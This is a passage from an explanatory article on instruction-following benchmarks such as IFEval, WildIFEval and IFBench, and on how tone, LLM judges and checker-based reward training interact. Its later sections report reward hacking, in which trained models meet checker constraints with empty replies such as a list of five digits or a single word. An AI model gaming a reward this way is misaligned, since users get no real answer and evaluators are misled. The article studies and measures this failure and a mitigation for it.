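| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

The 61.8% is the relative fall from the first column to the last for Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model. For GPT-5, the most reliable model in the study, the fall was 18.3%. Both figures compare passing one prompt with passing all ten in a group, which is harder even if the new wording is no harder than the old, so neither measures a drop in average accuracy. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, independently of the others, it would have passed all ten in 66% of groups. It did better because its failures clustered in the same groups.

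The rephrasing column sets an upper limit on how much average accuracy can have fallen. GPT-5 passed all four versions in 90.4% of groups, so it passed at least 90.4% of the rephrased prompts, and its average accuracy fell by at most 5.5 points. Qwen3 0.6B's could have fallen by as much as 16.6 points.

The other two kinds of change also make some tasks harder, since "around 450 words" leaves less room than "at least 400". A pilot experiment gives cleaner evidence of instability. Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with a word limit and varied the limit from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make Qwen3-8B fail many of the prompts, even though the second limit is slightly easier and any reply that meets the first also meets it.

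The rankings also changed. Google's Gemma 3 27B came 17th among the 26 open models on the original prompts and 7th on groups of ten. Sampling error may explain part of this rise, because Gemma's score of 61.6% on the groups has a margin of error of about four points and the second-placed open model scored only 63.4%.

Training a seven-billion-parameter model on prompts closely related to IFEval's steadily raised its group score, while training it on general instructions slightly lowered the score. A developer can also use a checker to remedy failures, by generating several replies to each prompt and keeping one that passes. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3-4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B. This remedy isn't available for tone, because no program can pick out a warm condolence message in the same way.

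### The Stability Trap

If the gain in reliability came simply from avoiding unstable judges, judges should be less consistent on tone than on countable constraints. Shergadwala tested this in *The Stability Trap* (January 2026), using the two human-resources applications that write performance reviews and career statements.

Four models wrote 320 texts for 80 fictional employees. The models whose size is public range from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. The same four models then scored every text 90 times each, with settings that minimise random variation. For each application, they answered eight objective questions, such as whether the text kept to its word limit, and seven subjective ones, such as whether the tone was constructive or motivational.

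| Application | Questions | Same verdict when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Performance review | Objective | 99.88% |
| Performance review | Subjective | 99.98% |
| Career statement | Objective | 99.30% |
| Career statement | Subjective | 99.99% |

The subjective verdicts were slightly *more* stable than the objective ones. By this measure, dropping tone gains nothing.

The judges' explanations were far less stable. Shergadwala extracted the core of each explanation, such as a number, a quotation or a short assertion, and used software to group the ones that matched. The stability score for each question was the share of runs in the largest group. For the word limits, the score was 19% in the performance reviews and 30% in the career statements. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another while giving the same verdict. Questions about specific items, such as whether the text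 named at least two of the employee's skills, scored above 90%.

Figures for the subjective questions ranged from 35% for whether a career statement felt action-oriented to 83% for whether its headline was punchy, with 53% for empathy and 71% for a constructive tone.

Some of these low scores may not reflect errors by the judge. A text has one word count under a given convention, so a judge that reports both 185 and 192 is wrong at least once. But "transform" and "lead" can both make a career statement action-oriented, so a judge that cites a different word each time may be right every time. The threshold for grouping explanations was also strict enough to separate 155 from 156. The same threshold applied to sentences about tone, so two explanations that made the same point in different words could have counted as different.

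The verdicts may be stable because the judge tends to give the same answer whatever the message. A judge that always answers "yes" agrees with itself perfectly, like Carl, who never marked a message as effusive. Shergadwala raises this possibility but didn't test whether the verdicts were correct. The settings and the yes/no format probably also made the verdicts more stable. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had judges score news summaries from 1 to 5. Disagreement between repeated runs was near zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 with random variation turned down, but reached 0.246 for GPT-6 Luna.

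Shergadwala recommends using code to check everything that code can verify and using LLM judges only for meaning and style. The word-count results are good evidence for using code where possible, but they are not a reason to remove tone from the benchmark. Whether judges can score tone accurately depends on how closely their verdicts match people's.

### Why a consistent judge can disagree with people

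Repeating a judgement reveals only the errors that change between runs, so a bias that affects every run stays hidden. The 2023 paper "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" demonstrated one such bias by padding 23 answers with reworded copies of their own lists. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. A judge that reliably prefers padding will give the same verdict on every run, but someone who wanted a short condolence message will disagree with it.

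On LLMBar's Adversarial set, GPT-4 with a simple prompt was right 73.1% of the time and chose the same reply in both orders for 89.0% of pairs. On the other 11.0%, it was right in one order and wrong in the other, which contributes 5.5 points to its accuracy. The remaining 67.6 points come from pairs it got right in both orders. GPT-4 therefore chose the wrong reply in both orders on an estimated 89.0 − 67.6 = 21.4% of pairs.

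Making the judge more consistent didn't make it more accurate. With a prompt that included general rules, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 91.0% of pairs and was right 80.8% of the time. Zeng and colleagues then had it write out its reasoning for both orders and reconcile any conflict. Consistency rose to 96.8%, but accuracy was 80.3%. By the same arithmetic, the share of pairs it got wrong in both orders rose from 14.7% to 18.1%.

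Agreement among several judges can mislead in the same way. Han and Kim had a language model clarify the parts of a scoring guide on which five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. The judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change (estimated change −0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and chat dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

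The contrast is starker in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), where three LLM judges and three people rated how comprehensive a model's legal reasoning was. Agreement (alpha) was 0.41 among the judges and only 0.09 among the people. The judges' scores correlated weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33), and the paper concludes that the judges share a pattern that doesn't match human judgement.

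The low correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because people who agree so little also produce a noisy average. If we take 0.09 as the approximate reliability of one person's ratings, the average of three has a reliability of

3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

By the attenuation formula, even a judge that perfectly matched what the three people have in common would then have an expected correlation of only about √0.23, or 0.48. The best of the three LLM judges reached roughly two-thirds of that ceiling, and the worst one-third.

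## What do users ask for that a program cannot check?

IFEval uses constraints that its builders invented, so its prompts don't show what people ask for when they have a task of their own. *WildIFEval* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) collects requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations between people and language models on sites such as Chatbot Arena. One user wanted a 100-word summary of computer science for a high school student. A program can count the words, but it can't check whether a high school student would follow the explanation.

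The first version of WildIFEval had 11,813 tasks. The revised version has 7,523 tasks and 24,731 different constraints, with an average of 3.25 constraints per task, according to Paper Notes' summary, *WildIFEval*. IFEval's prompts have fewer constraints. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), which copies IFEval's mix for its own tests, uses one constraint in 56.4% of prompts, two in 33.1% and three in 10.5%, an average of about 1.5.

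### From chat logs to eight types

Language models did most of the sorting for WildIFEval:

1. Lior and colleagues took the first message of each conversation and removed those that were toxic, about coding or not in English.
2. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, judged whether each remaining message set a task with constraints. The researchers kept the 10% of messages for which it gave "yes" the highest probability.
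3. Another model split each task into separate constraints. Human annotators checked 100 of these splits and gave them average marks between 4.64 and 4.77 out of 5 for correctness, completeness and independence.
4. A model assigned each constraint to one of eight types.

The examples below come from the dataset and from the instructions for the model that assigned the types.

| Type | Example | What settles it |
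|---|---|---|
| Include / Avoid | Leave out a competitor's brand name | A text search |
| Focus / Emphasis | Stress the importance of teamwork | Reading it |
| Style and Tone | Be playful and whimsical | Interpretation |
| Persona and Role | Answer as a grumpy old man | Interpretation |
| Format and Structure | Put the data in a table | A program |
| Length | At most 150 words | A word counter |
| Ensure Quality | Make sure the answer isn't biased | Interpretation |
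| Editing | Keep the meaning of the original sentence | Reading it |

A single type can contain both constraints that a program can check and constraints that it can't. Include / Avoid, for example, covers requests to mention a brand name, which a text search can find, and requests like "include a call to action", which a reader has to judge.

The most common types, Include / Avoid and Focus / Emphasis, both concern content. The filter in step 2 partly determines how common each type appears. It kept only messages with a probability score above about 0.94, while the median score was 0.07, so WildIFEval contains only messages with obvious constraints. The filter's instructions also listed phrases that signal a constraint, such as "write as if you were" and "avoid mentioning", but none about tone. This list may have favoured personas and exclusions over requests for warmth. Paper Notes reports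 that the filter agreed with human judgement 75.8% of the time.

The labels also introduce errors. Each constraint gets a single type, although Lior and colleagues acknowledge that some fit several. The model labeled an instruction to keep a literature review "concise and academic" as Length, so the Style and Tone count omits a request about style. The shares of the eight types are therefore rough estimates, and they cover only what users stated. Someone who asks for a condolence message without mentioning warmth probably still wants it to be warm, but WildIFEval does not record that preference.

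### Do real and checkable instructions overlap?

Surge AI (2025), which helped Meta build the rival benchmark AdvancedIF, argues that the instructions people give and the instructions a program can verify have "almost no overlap". As an example of what IFEval tests, it quotes a prompt for a research proposal without commas or the letter "c". It asks how anyone could write code to verify "maintain a professional tone" or a vegetarian's request for three restaurant suggestions.

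WildIFEval allows a rough test of this. Seven of the tasks that Lior and colleagues print in full contain 20 constraints between them:

- A program could check about eight, such as a poem's 16 lines, a 150-word limit and a mention of five named divisions of women's bodybuilding. One of the eight, a request for short sentences, would first need a number.
- Nine take a reader but leave little room for taste. One example is whether a yoga coach's feedback adds mistakes that the student didn't make.
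- Three are matters of tone or persona: acting as the yoga coach, sounding professional and encouraging, and being concise and academic.

The researchers chose these tasks as illustrations, so the proportions could be very different in the whole dataset. But eight out of 20 is hard to reconcile with a claim of almost no overlap.

Surge's claim is better supported if it is about whole prompts. A program could check every constraint in only two of the seven tasks, the one with the short sentences and one that asks the model to copy restaurant names and descriptions from an article in a fixed format. If 40% of constraints were checkable, independently of one another, a program could fully score only about 6% (0.4³) of prompts with three constraints. Most real prompts would then combine checkable and uncheckable constraints, like the one for the condolence message.

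*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) drew on the same chat logs and found requests as odd as anything in IFEval. Users told models not to write the word "and", to use no word longer than nine letters and to replace every "c" with a "b". These conversations date from April to August 2023, when many people visiting such sites may have been testing the models rather than getting work done. Surge's own example of a realistic instruction is a set of rules for a fitness coach. The coach must be bubbly and encouraging, but it must also follow four rules that a program can check: use no more than two emojis, no exclamation points and no Markdown (a way of marking up text for formatting), and refuse one kind of request with a fixed sentence.

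This dispute makes it easy to overlook constraints that need a reader to check them but aren't a matter of opinion, such as the vegetarian's request in Surge's example. If the small sample is representative, IFEval excludes more objective requirements than subjective ones by using only those that code can check.

### Tone that judges agree on

SEQUOR also excluded subjective constraints, but it used a different test from IFEval's. It paired each constraint with 100 tasks, had small models write replies, and asked three LLM judges whether each reply met the constraint. It kept the constraint if all three agreed in at least 70% of cases. The paper gives "Write a creative response" as an example of the kind of constraint this step removes. "All responses must be snarky" passed, as did requests for humour and irony, a rap battle and an answer that is "absurd and hilarious".

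So some requests about tone pass a test of agreement, at least among models, and they tend to be the extreme ones. A rap battle is easier to recognise than a message that is warm but not effusive, because readers of the message have to agree on how much warmth is right. Model judges can also agree with one another and still disagree with people, as Han and Kim found with news summaries, so the test may keep some constraints on which human readers would disagree.

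SEQUOR also tests whether a model keeps following an instruction later in a conversation, which IFEval doesn't measure. Canaverde and colleagues simulated 50-turn conversations. When the user gave a single constraint in the first turn, the models' average accuracy fell by 26% by the last turn. When the user added constraints until there were three, it fell by 63%. A customer who sets a tone in the first message presumably wants it to last. But IFEval's omission of long conversations has nothing to do with subjectivity, since a program could easily check a word limit at every turn.

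### Can a checkable score stand in for the rest?

Even if a program cannot check most of what users want, leaving those criteria out of a benchmark would do little harm if models that keep to word limits also got the tone right. Lior and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They had an LLM judge score 14 models on WildIFEval and compared the resulting ranking with rankings from established benchmarks.

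Their measure is Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of all pairs of models that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Tau with WildIFEval |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge, by multiple choice | 0.96 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 0.93 |
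| IFEval | Verifiable constraints | 0.90 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 0.87 |
| ARC-C | School science questions | 0.82 |

A tau of 0.90 means that IFEval and WildIFEval put 95% of model pairs in the same order. Lior and colleagues take this as a sign that the two tests assess models similarly. But MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, predicts the WildIFEval ranking even better, and a programming test predicts it almost as well, although WildIFEval contains no coding tasks. MMLU does not test tone, so a similar ranking is not a good reason to leave tone out of a benchmark.

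This is probably because all six tests reflect how large and capable a model is overall. The 14 models range from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and large models beat small ones at nearly everything. Models of similar size scored similarly. On the first version of WildIFEval, models with two to three billion parameters met between 39% and 43% of constraints, and those with eight to nine billion met between 49% and 51%.

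An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 14 models come in seven sizes, with two models of each size. On both of two tests, a larger model always beats a smaller one, but the order of two models of the same size is a coin toss. There are 91 pairs of models. The tests agree on all 84 pairs of different sizes and, on average, on half of the seven pairs of equal size. The expected tau is

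(84 + 3.5 − 3.5) / 91 ≈ 0.92

This is higher than the figure for IFEval, but neither test would help predict which of two models of the same size would score higher on the other. Buyers usually face that kind of choice, because it is already clear that a model with 671 billion parameters writes better than one with half a billion. The published figures are consistent with IFEval being useless for such choices, but they don't show that it is.

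### Rankings by type of constraint

Lior and colleagues also ranked the models separately on each of the eight types. Most of these rankings are similar. The ranking by Persona and Role closely matches the one by Style and Tone but is much less similar to the others, and the ranking by Length is unlike any of the others.

The spread of sizes also pushes these correlations up, so a low one is more informative than a high one. Scoring every type with the same judge has a similar effect, because a judge that favours a certain model's prose may score it higher on all eight. Some rankings still diverge, which suggests that playing a role is partly a separate skill. The type whose ranking least resembles the others is the one a program checks best, which is evidence against using word counts as a proxy for tone.

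Part of the gap may come from the judge, since language models count badly. Paper Notes describes a comparison on 700 length constraints in which DeepSeek-V3, the judge for the revised version, agreed with a word-counting program 86.66% of the time. The two disagreed on about one verdict in eight, enough to change the ranking of closely matched models.

All the models did worst on length. This could support IFEval's approach of testing what models still get wrong and leaving out what they handle well, but only if the judge was right to pass them on tone. In the first version, people checked the judge's verdicts on 20 responses and agreed with 15, which is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 53% to 89%. Tone would also look easy if the judge accepted any friendly-sounding reply as "encouraging".

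Asking a model to adopt a persona can also affect how well it follows checkable constraints. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* tested models on IFEval-style constraints with and without an assigned persona. The persona reduced compliance mainly with constraints that compete with what the role would naturally say. WildIFEval's users seldom combined a persona with a length or format constraint, so a program would have little to check in many of their persona requests. When a request does include both, a score from prompts without personas may overestimate compliance.

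### When the user wants to be heard

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 49 models on emotional support, where tone is most of the task. The models came from eight families and were released over 24 months. Language models wrote the scenarios, 30 for each of seven areas such as grief, loneliness and trauma. GPT-5.5 played the person in distress for three turns, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the conversation from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions. Five judges from different developers scored a subset.

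The main finding came from the dimension "advice restraint", which means not rushing to give advice when someone wants to be heard. If a user writes that her mother has died and she can't sleep, a reply that only lists five sleep tips would score badly.

Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, OpenAI's score for advice restraint fell by 2.44 points (95% interval 1.67 to 3.17). It was the only fall of more than one point among 26 steps from one model generation to the next. The average over all nine dimensions fell by only 0.32. Advice restraint accounts for 0.27 of that, because the dimensions are weighted equally. Adding tone to a benchmark therefore does little good if its builders report only an overall average.

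IFEval would not have revealed the drop in advice restraint either, because GPT-5 passed nearly all of the benchmark's original prompts in the tests by Dong and colleagues. GPT-5.4, a later model, regained about 1.7 points of advice restraint.

Huang and colleagues then repeated the scenarios with an added instruction to reflect and validate, and to give advice only if asked. GPT-5's score rose by 3.46 points, which put it above GPT-4.1's usual score. Two judges from other developers scored the same replies and found gains of 1.67 and 1.50, less than half as large but still clear. GPT-5 could evidently withhold advice when told to, but gave it by default.

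This complicates the case for adding tone to instruction-following benchmarks. GPT-5 would have scored well on a benchmark that included "listen, don't give advice" as a constraint, because the model followed that instruction. The fault appeared only when the user left the wish unstated, as a grieving person probably would. WildIFEval would also miss the fault, because its filter keeps only messages with explicit constraints.

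### How far to trust the finding

The study's broader claims are less well supported than its result for GPT-5. By Huang and colleagues' own count, advice restraint was the lowest-scoring dimension in 18 of 36 combinations of model and test set, although they call it the lowest for every leading model. On their scoreboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 9.17 for advice restraint and 7.95 for matching the user's emotional intensity.

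The paper's title asks whether capability transfers to subjective behaviour, and the paper concludes that it does so unevenly. The main comparisons use a model's generation and size instead of its scores on objective benchmarks. Among 15 Qwen models, the quality of emotional support had a rank correlation of 0.80 with generation and 0.57 with the number of parameters. Newer models also tend to do better on objective tests, so the 0.80 correlation looks more like transfer than its absence. Six steps between generations raised advice restraint by more than two points. The data are consistent with the view that subjective behaviour usually improves along with everything else but can drop sharply without the average showing it.

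There is also the question of whether the scores measure what people in distress would value. Huang and colleagues argue that human ratings are too inconsistent to serve as a standard, because people's scores for this kind of conversation correlate at only about 0.45 with one another. They try to establish trust in other ways. In one part of the study, a language model proposed changes to the scoring guide, and the researchers' program kept a change only if it raised the product

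*F* = discrimination × reliability × transfer × orthogonality

Discrimination is how well the scores separate models, transfer is how well they carry over to scenarios held back for testing, and orthogonality is how little the dimensions overlap. Multiplying the four factors stops a change from succeeding by improving one while ruining another. But none of the factors measures agreement with people, so a stable preference that all the judges share, perhaps for a certain style of sympathy, could score well on all four.

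On real conversations between people seeking and giving support, Claude's scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 with those of three other judges. Over 64 conversations, the judges' combined scores correlated at about 0.40 with the participants' own ratings, and at just 0.15 on a measure that handles tied ratings better. Huang and colleagues consider 0.40 close to the best possible because people agree with one another at only 0.45. But if 0.45 is the reliability of one person's rating, an error-free judge could reach √0.45, or about 0.67, according to the attenuation formula.

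The best support for the GPT-5 result comes from a word-based measure of how often a reply offers unsolicited advice, which doesn't rely on a judge's opinion of tone. By this measure, GPT-5 offered such advice about 1.9 times as often as GPT-4.1. A program can count this sign of tone at little expense, but the measure would not replace the judges, because its correlation with their scores for advice restraint was only −0.34 across some 50 models.

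### How often tone matters

How much this matters to the public depends on how people use these systems. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a study of 1.5 million conversations on its consumer plans up to mid-2025. About three-quarters of the conversations involved practical guidance, finding information or writing. Users sought things such as information or advice in 49% of messages, tried to get a task done in 40%, and were "expressing" in 11%, a category that covers personal reflection, exploration and play.

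Emotional support makes up a small part of this. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages and games and role-play at 0.4%, and concludes that most people treat ChatGPT as a tool rather than a friend. At 2.5 billion messages a day, though, 1.9% is about 48 million. Some of the people sending them will be recently bereaved or otherwise distressed, and for them a badly judged reply is worse than a missed word limit.

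Tone probably matters more often in ordinary correspondence, where a complaint to a supplier or a refusal to a job applicant can fail because of its tone alone. According to The Hustle's *Most people use ChatGPT for ‘practical guidance’*, writing accounted for 40% of work-related requests in June 2025. OpenAI estimates that roughly 30% of use is for work, so writing for work would be about 12% of all ChatGPT use, six times the share for relationships and reflection.

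In about two-thirds of writing requests, users want existing text edited, summarised, translated or critiqued. A good edit has to keep the writer's meaning and usually her style. Code can measure how many words changed, but only someone who knows how she writes can judge whether the edited text still sounds like her.

These figures describe topics and purposes, but not how many users asked for a particular tone or would have minded the wrong one. A frightened patient's question about a diagnosis presumably counts as a request for information or guidance, just as a nursing student's would.

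OpenAI takes the growth and high ratings of "asking" as a sign that people value ChatGPT most as an advisor, not only for completing tasks. On that view, being helpful includes working out what kind of answer a person can use. The patient and the student may need the same facts in very different words. If neither sets a word limit or bans commas, IFEval's checker has nothing to check in either reply.

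## What happens when models are ranked and trained on checkable constraints alone?

Developers can use a checker to train a model as well as to test it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several replies to a prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The method suits word limits and keywords because a program can score millions of replies with little computation. But anything the checker doesn't measure, such as tone, is then missing from the training goal as well as the test.

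### A harder set of constraints

By 2025 many models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only two billion parameters. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues argue in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) that most of these models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types and had not learned to follow precise instructions in general. To test this, they built IFBench, which has 58 new constraint types. They collected some from people who use language models and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept only constraints that a short program could verify.

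Most of the benchmark's 300 prompts combine a constraint with a real user's request from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. The researchers used requests left out of WildChat's public release so that no model could have trained on them, and annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. The constraints include ending every sentence with an emoji, using an exact quantity of numbers, and writing two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50%.

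The low scores may reflect difficulty rather than overfitting, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included difficult constraints. One of their training experiments is better evidence of overfitting. They trained a model on IFEval's constraint types but with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences where the test used 1 to 20. This model consistently scored lower on IFEval than models whose training covered the test's range. Dong and colleagues similarly found that changing a limit from 600 to 610 words could cause failures.

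### Training against the checker

For training, Pyatkin and colleagues took ordinary requests from a public dataset and attached up to five or six constraints to each. These came from IFEval's 25 types and from 29 others written for the purpose, none of them in IFBench. The model wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and each reply earned

reward = Σ *vᵢ* × *mᵢ* × *wᵢ*

where *vᵢ* is the checker's verdict on constraint *i*, and the multiplier *mᵢ* and weight *wᵢ* set how much that constraint counts. If all constraints count equally, the reward is proportional to the number that the reply meets.

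This sum doesn't depend on the request, so the reply "Maria died. Sorry." to the condolence prompt gets the same score as a kind 70-word message that names Maria.

The table shows results for Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model had already been trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The last column gives results for a run that added a second reward.

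| Test | What it measures | Before | After RLVR | With a preference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Constraint types used in training | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | New constraint types | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | An LLM judge's preference on general requests | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 84.3 | 83.2 | – |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 68.7 | 66.4 | – |
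| BBH | Mixed reasoning | 68.7 | 68.9 | – |

The rise on IFEval is unsurprising, since the model was trained on that benchmark's constraint types. The rise on IFBench is more impressive because its constraint types were new to the model. Accuracy on constraints about individual words, such as a ban on consecutive words with the same first letter, rose from 7.0% to 48.1%.

The model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell by more than a third, which Pyatkin and colleagues describe as slight harm. The benchmark's prompts are general requests that seldom include checkable constraints, so conflicts between constraints and requests are unlikely to explain the fall. The training seems to have made the model's answers to ordinary requests worse.

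The reward didn't measure mathematics, knowledge or reasoning either, yet those scores hardly changed, so leaving a quality out of the reward doesn't automatically damage it. The risk is greater when giving up the quality makes the checks easier to pass. Suppose a prompt forbids using any word more than five times, and each sentence has a 5% chance of breaking the rule. A ten-sentence explanation passes about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and a single sentence passes 95% of the time, so training favours the single sentence.

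A minimum length has the opposite effect. Pyatkin and colleagues show a model's answer to a math problem about discounts at a flower shop. The prompt required at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections and several unrelated keywords, including "interview" and "shoulder". The answer consists of the keywords repeated in bold.

### Adding a preference model

To make the model attend to the request again, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model, a program trained to predict which replies people prefer. With *V* for the checker's reward and *S* for the reward model's score, the new reward is

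- *V* + 1 if *V* is above 0 and *S* is above 7
- *V* − 0.5 if *V* is above 0 and *S* is 7 or less
- *V* if *V* is 0 or less

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. If a prompt has one constraint worth one point, a good reply that passes earns 2 and a poor reply that passes earns 0.5. A reply that fails earns 0 however good it is, so it scores below even a poor reply that passes.

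The second reward restored 10.3 of the 12.2 points lost on AlpacaEval 2, but the model kept only 5.0 of the 11.1 points gained on IFEval and 4.5 of the 19.1 gained on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues write that it "scores slightly lower on instruction following", which understates the loss of three-quarters of the gain on IFBench. Some of the loss may come from other differences between the runs, since this run used eight replies per prompt instead of 16 and its reported scores are from step 1,100.

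A reward model learns from people's preferences, so it brings back the subjective judgement that checkers were meant to avoid. Its single overall score may reflect tone but doesn't show how much tone affected it.

### Full marks for five digits

Larger models can also satisfy a checker without answering the user. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave current frontier models IFBench requests with and without the added constraints. They scored the constrained replies on constraint satisfaction and response quality. Constraint satisfaction, IFBench's usual score, is the share of prompts for which the reply passes the checker on every constraint. Response quality is how well a reply answers the request, rated from 1 to 10 and averaged over three LLM judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

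Every model compared this way answered well when given the request alone. Adding a constraint lowered response quality, and the largest drops were among the models that satisfied constraints most often. Ranking models by IFBench score therefore tended to put models with worse answers nearer the top.

One example comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Prompt | Reply | Response quality | Checker |
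|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | A substantive explanation | 9.33 | – |
| The same request, with exactly five numbers | "No. 0 1 2 3 4," | 2.00 | Pass |

The checker finds five numbers in the reply (0, 1, 2, 3 and 4) and gives full credit. An explanation containing five numbers would also have passed, so the model could have met the constraint and still answered the question. But it's easier to get the count right by listing five digits than by writing an explanation and keeping track of every number in it.

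The pattern across models is weaker evidence than this example, because some of it would appear even if no model took shortcuts. Suppose following a constraint always lowers quality, so that every reply that follows its constraint scores 7 for quality and every reply that ignores it scores 9. A model that follows constraints 80% of the time would average 7.4, and one that follows them half the time would average 8.0. The first model would score lower even though it never wrote an empty answer. To show that training on checkers causes avoidable harm, researchers have to compare the same model before and after training.

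### The same models before and after

Yoon and colleagues first compared three pairs of published OLMo 3 models, each with one version from before RLVR and one from after. In all three pairs, the later version had higher constraint satisfaction and lower response quality. The training also covered other tasks, so the constraint checkers may not have caused the whole decline in quality.

Their own experiments isolate the cause better. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without written-out reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B on about 95,000 of Pyatkin and colleagues' training prompts. The only reward came from checkers. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, but average response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96, with declines in all five cases.

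Yoon and colleagues call this reward hacking, the usual term for raising a reward in ways that defeat its purpose. In one example, a user asked what a piece of code does and forbade using any word more than five times. Before training, the model gave a clear explanation that met the constraint and scored 7 for quality. After training, it replied only "config", which also met the constraint. Another user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained model listed the four words after the required marks but defined none of them.

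The problem was worst for constraints on individual words, which were the hardest to satisfy before training. After training, constraint satisfaction rose most for these constraints, quality fell most, and replies became markedly shorter, as expected from the earlier arithmetic about sentences.

### The term missing from the reward

Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. Let *x* be the request, *c* the constraints and *y* a reply. The probability of the reply, given both the request and the constraints, is

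*p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) = *p*(*c* | *y*, *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*c* | *x*)

The denominator is the same for every reply, so the most probable reply is the one that maximises

log *p*(*c* | *y*, *x*) + log *p*(*y* | *x*)

The first term is high when the reply meets the constraints, and a checker's result can be used in its place. The second is high when the request alone would be likely to produce the reply. Ordinary RLVR rewards only the first. "Maria died. Sorry." meets the length and name constraints, but its second term is very low because a model asked only for a condolence message would almost never write it.

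To estimate the second term, Yoon and colleagues use a frozen copy of the model from before RLVR. They give it the request without the constraints and average the log-probability it assigns to each token, or piece of a word, in the reply. For Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary RLVR lowered this average from −1.50 to −5.91, which is a drop in probability per token from about 22% (e⁻¹·⁵⁰) to 0.3%. After training, the model wrote replies that the original would hardly ever have given to the request.

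Rewarding likelihood directly did not solve the problem. Response quality dropped to 1.91, lower than the 2.16 that followed training on the checker alone. Likelihood is also a proxy for a good answer, and the model raised it by writing repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Average log-probability rose to −0.68, or about 51% per token, while replies grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 71% to 18%.

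Their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the original model writes one reply to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. The likelihoods of these two replies, given only the request, set the ends of the range, and the reply written with constraints normally sets the lower end.

| Likelihood of the new reply | Reward |
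|---|---|
| Below the lower mark | The checker's score |
| Between the marks | The checker's score, plus 0.1 if the reply meets at least one constraint |
| Above the upper mark | 0 |

The lower mark withholds the bonus from replies that fit the request less well than the original model's constrained reply did. The upper mark removes the incentive to write repetitive text. Response quality for Qwen3-1.7B was 4.01 with both marks, 3.51 without the upper mark and 2.16 without the lower mark.

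Across the five cases, CALIF gave these averages.

| | Before training | Checker alone | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | 26.98% | 44.93% | 34.64% |
| Response quality | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |

CALIF preserved quality, but it kept less than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction. Developers commonly use a simpler safeguard, which penalises a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, but this did worse. For Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty strong enough to restore quality left constraint satisfaction at 23.00%, barely above its starting point of 22.22%, while CALIF reached 28.78%.

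### Results on broader tests

Yoon and colleagues then tested the models on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, which use rubrics or LLM judges to assess requirements that a program can't check. Nine measures across five cases gave 45 comparisons with the original models. CALIF improved the score in 40 of them, and training on the checker alone improved it in 14. Several measures come from the same replies, so 40 out of 45 is weaker evidence than it would be if the comparisons were independent.

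ComplexBench shows most clearly what was lost. These are the results for Tülu 3 8B.

| ComplexBench measure | Before training | Checker alone | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and length | 51.43 | 55.35 | 55.10 |
| Word usage | 58.46 | 54.18 | 63.81 |
| Meaning | 60.80 | 56.43 | 64.76 |
| Usefulness and factual accuracy | 58.89 | 49.99 | 58.60 |

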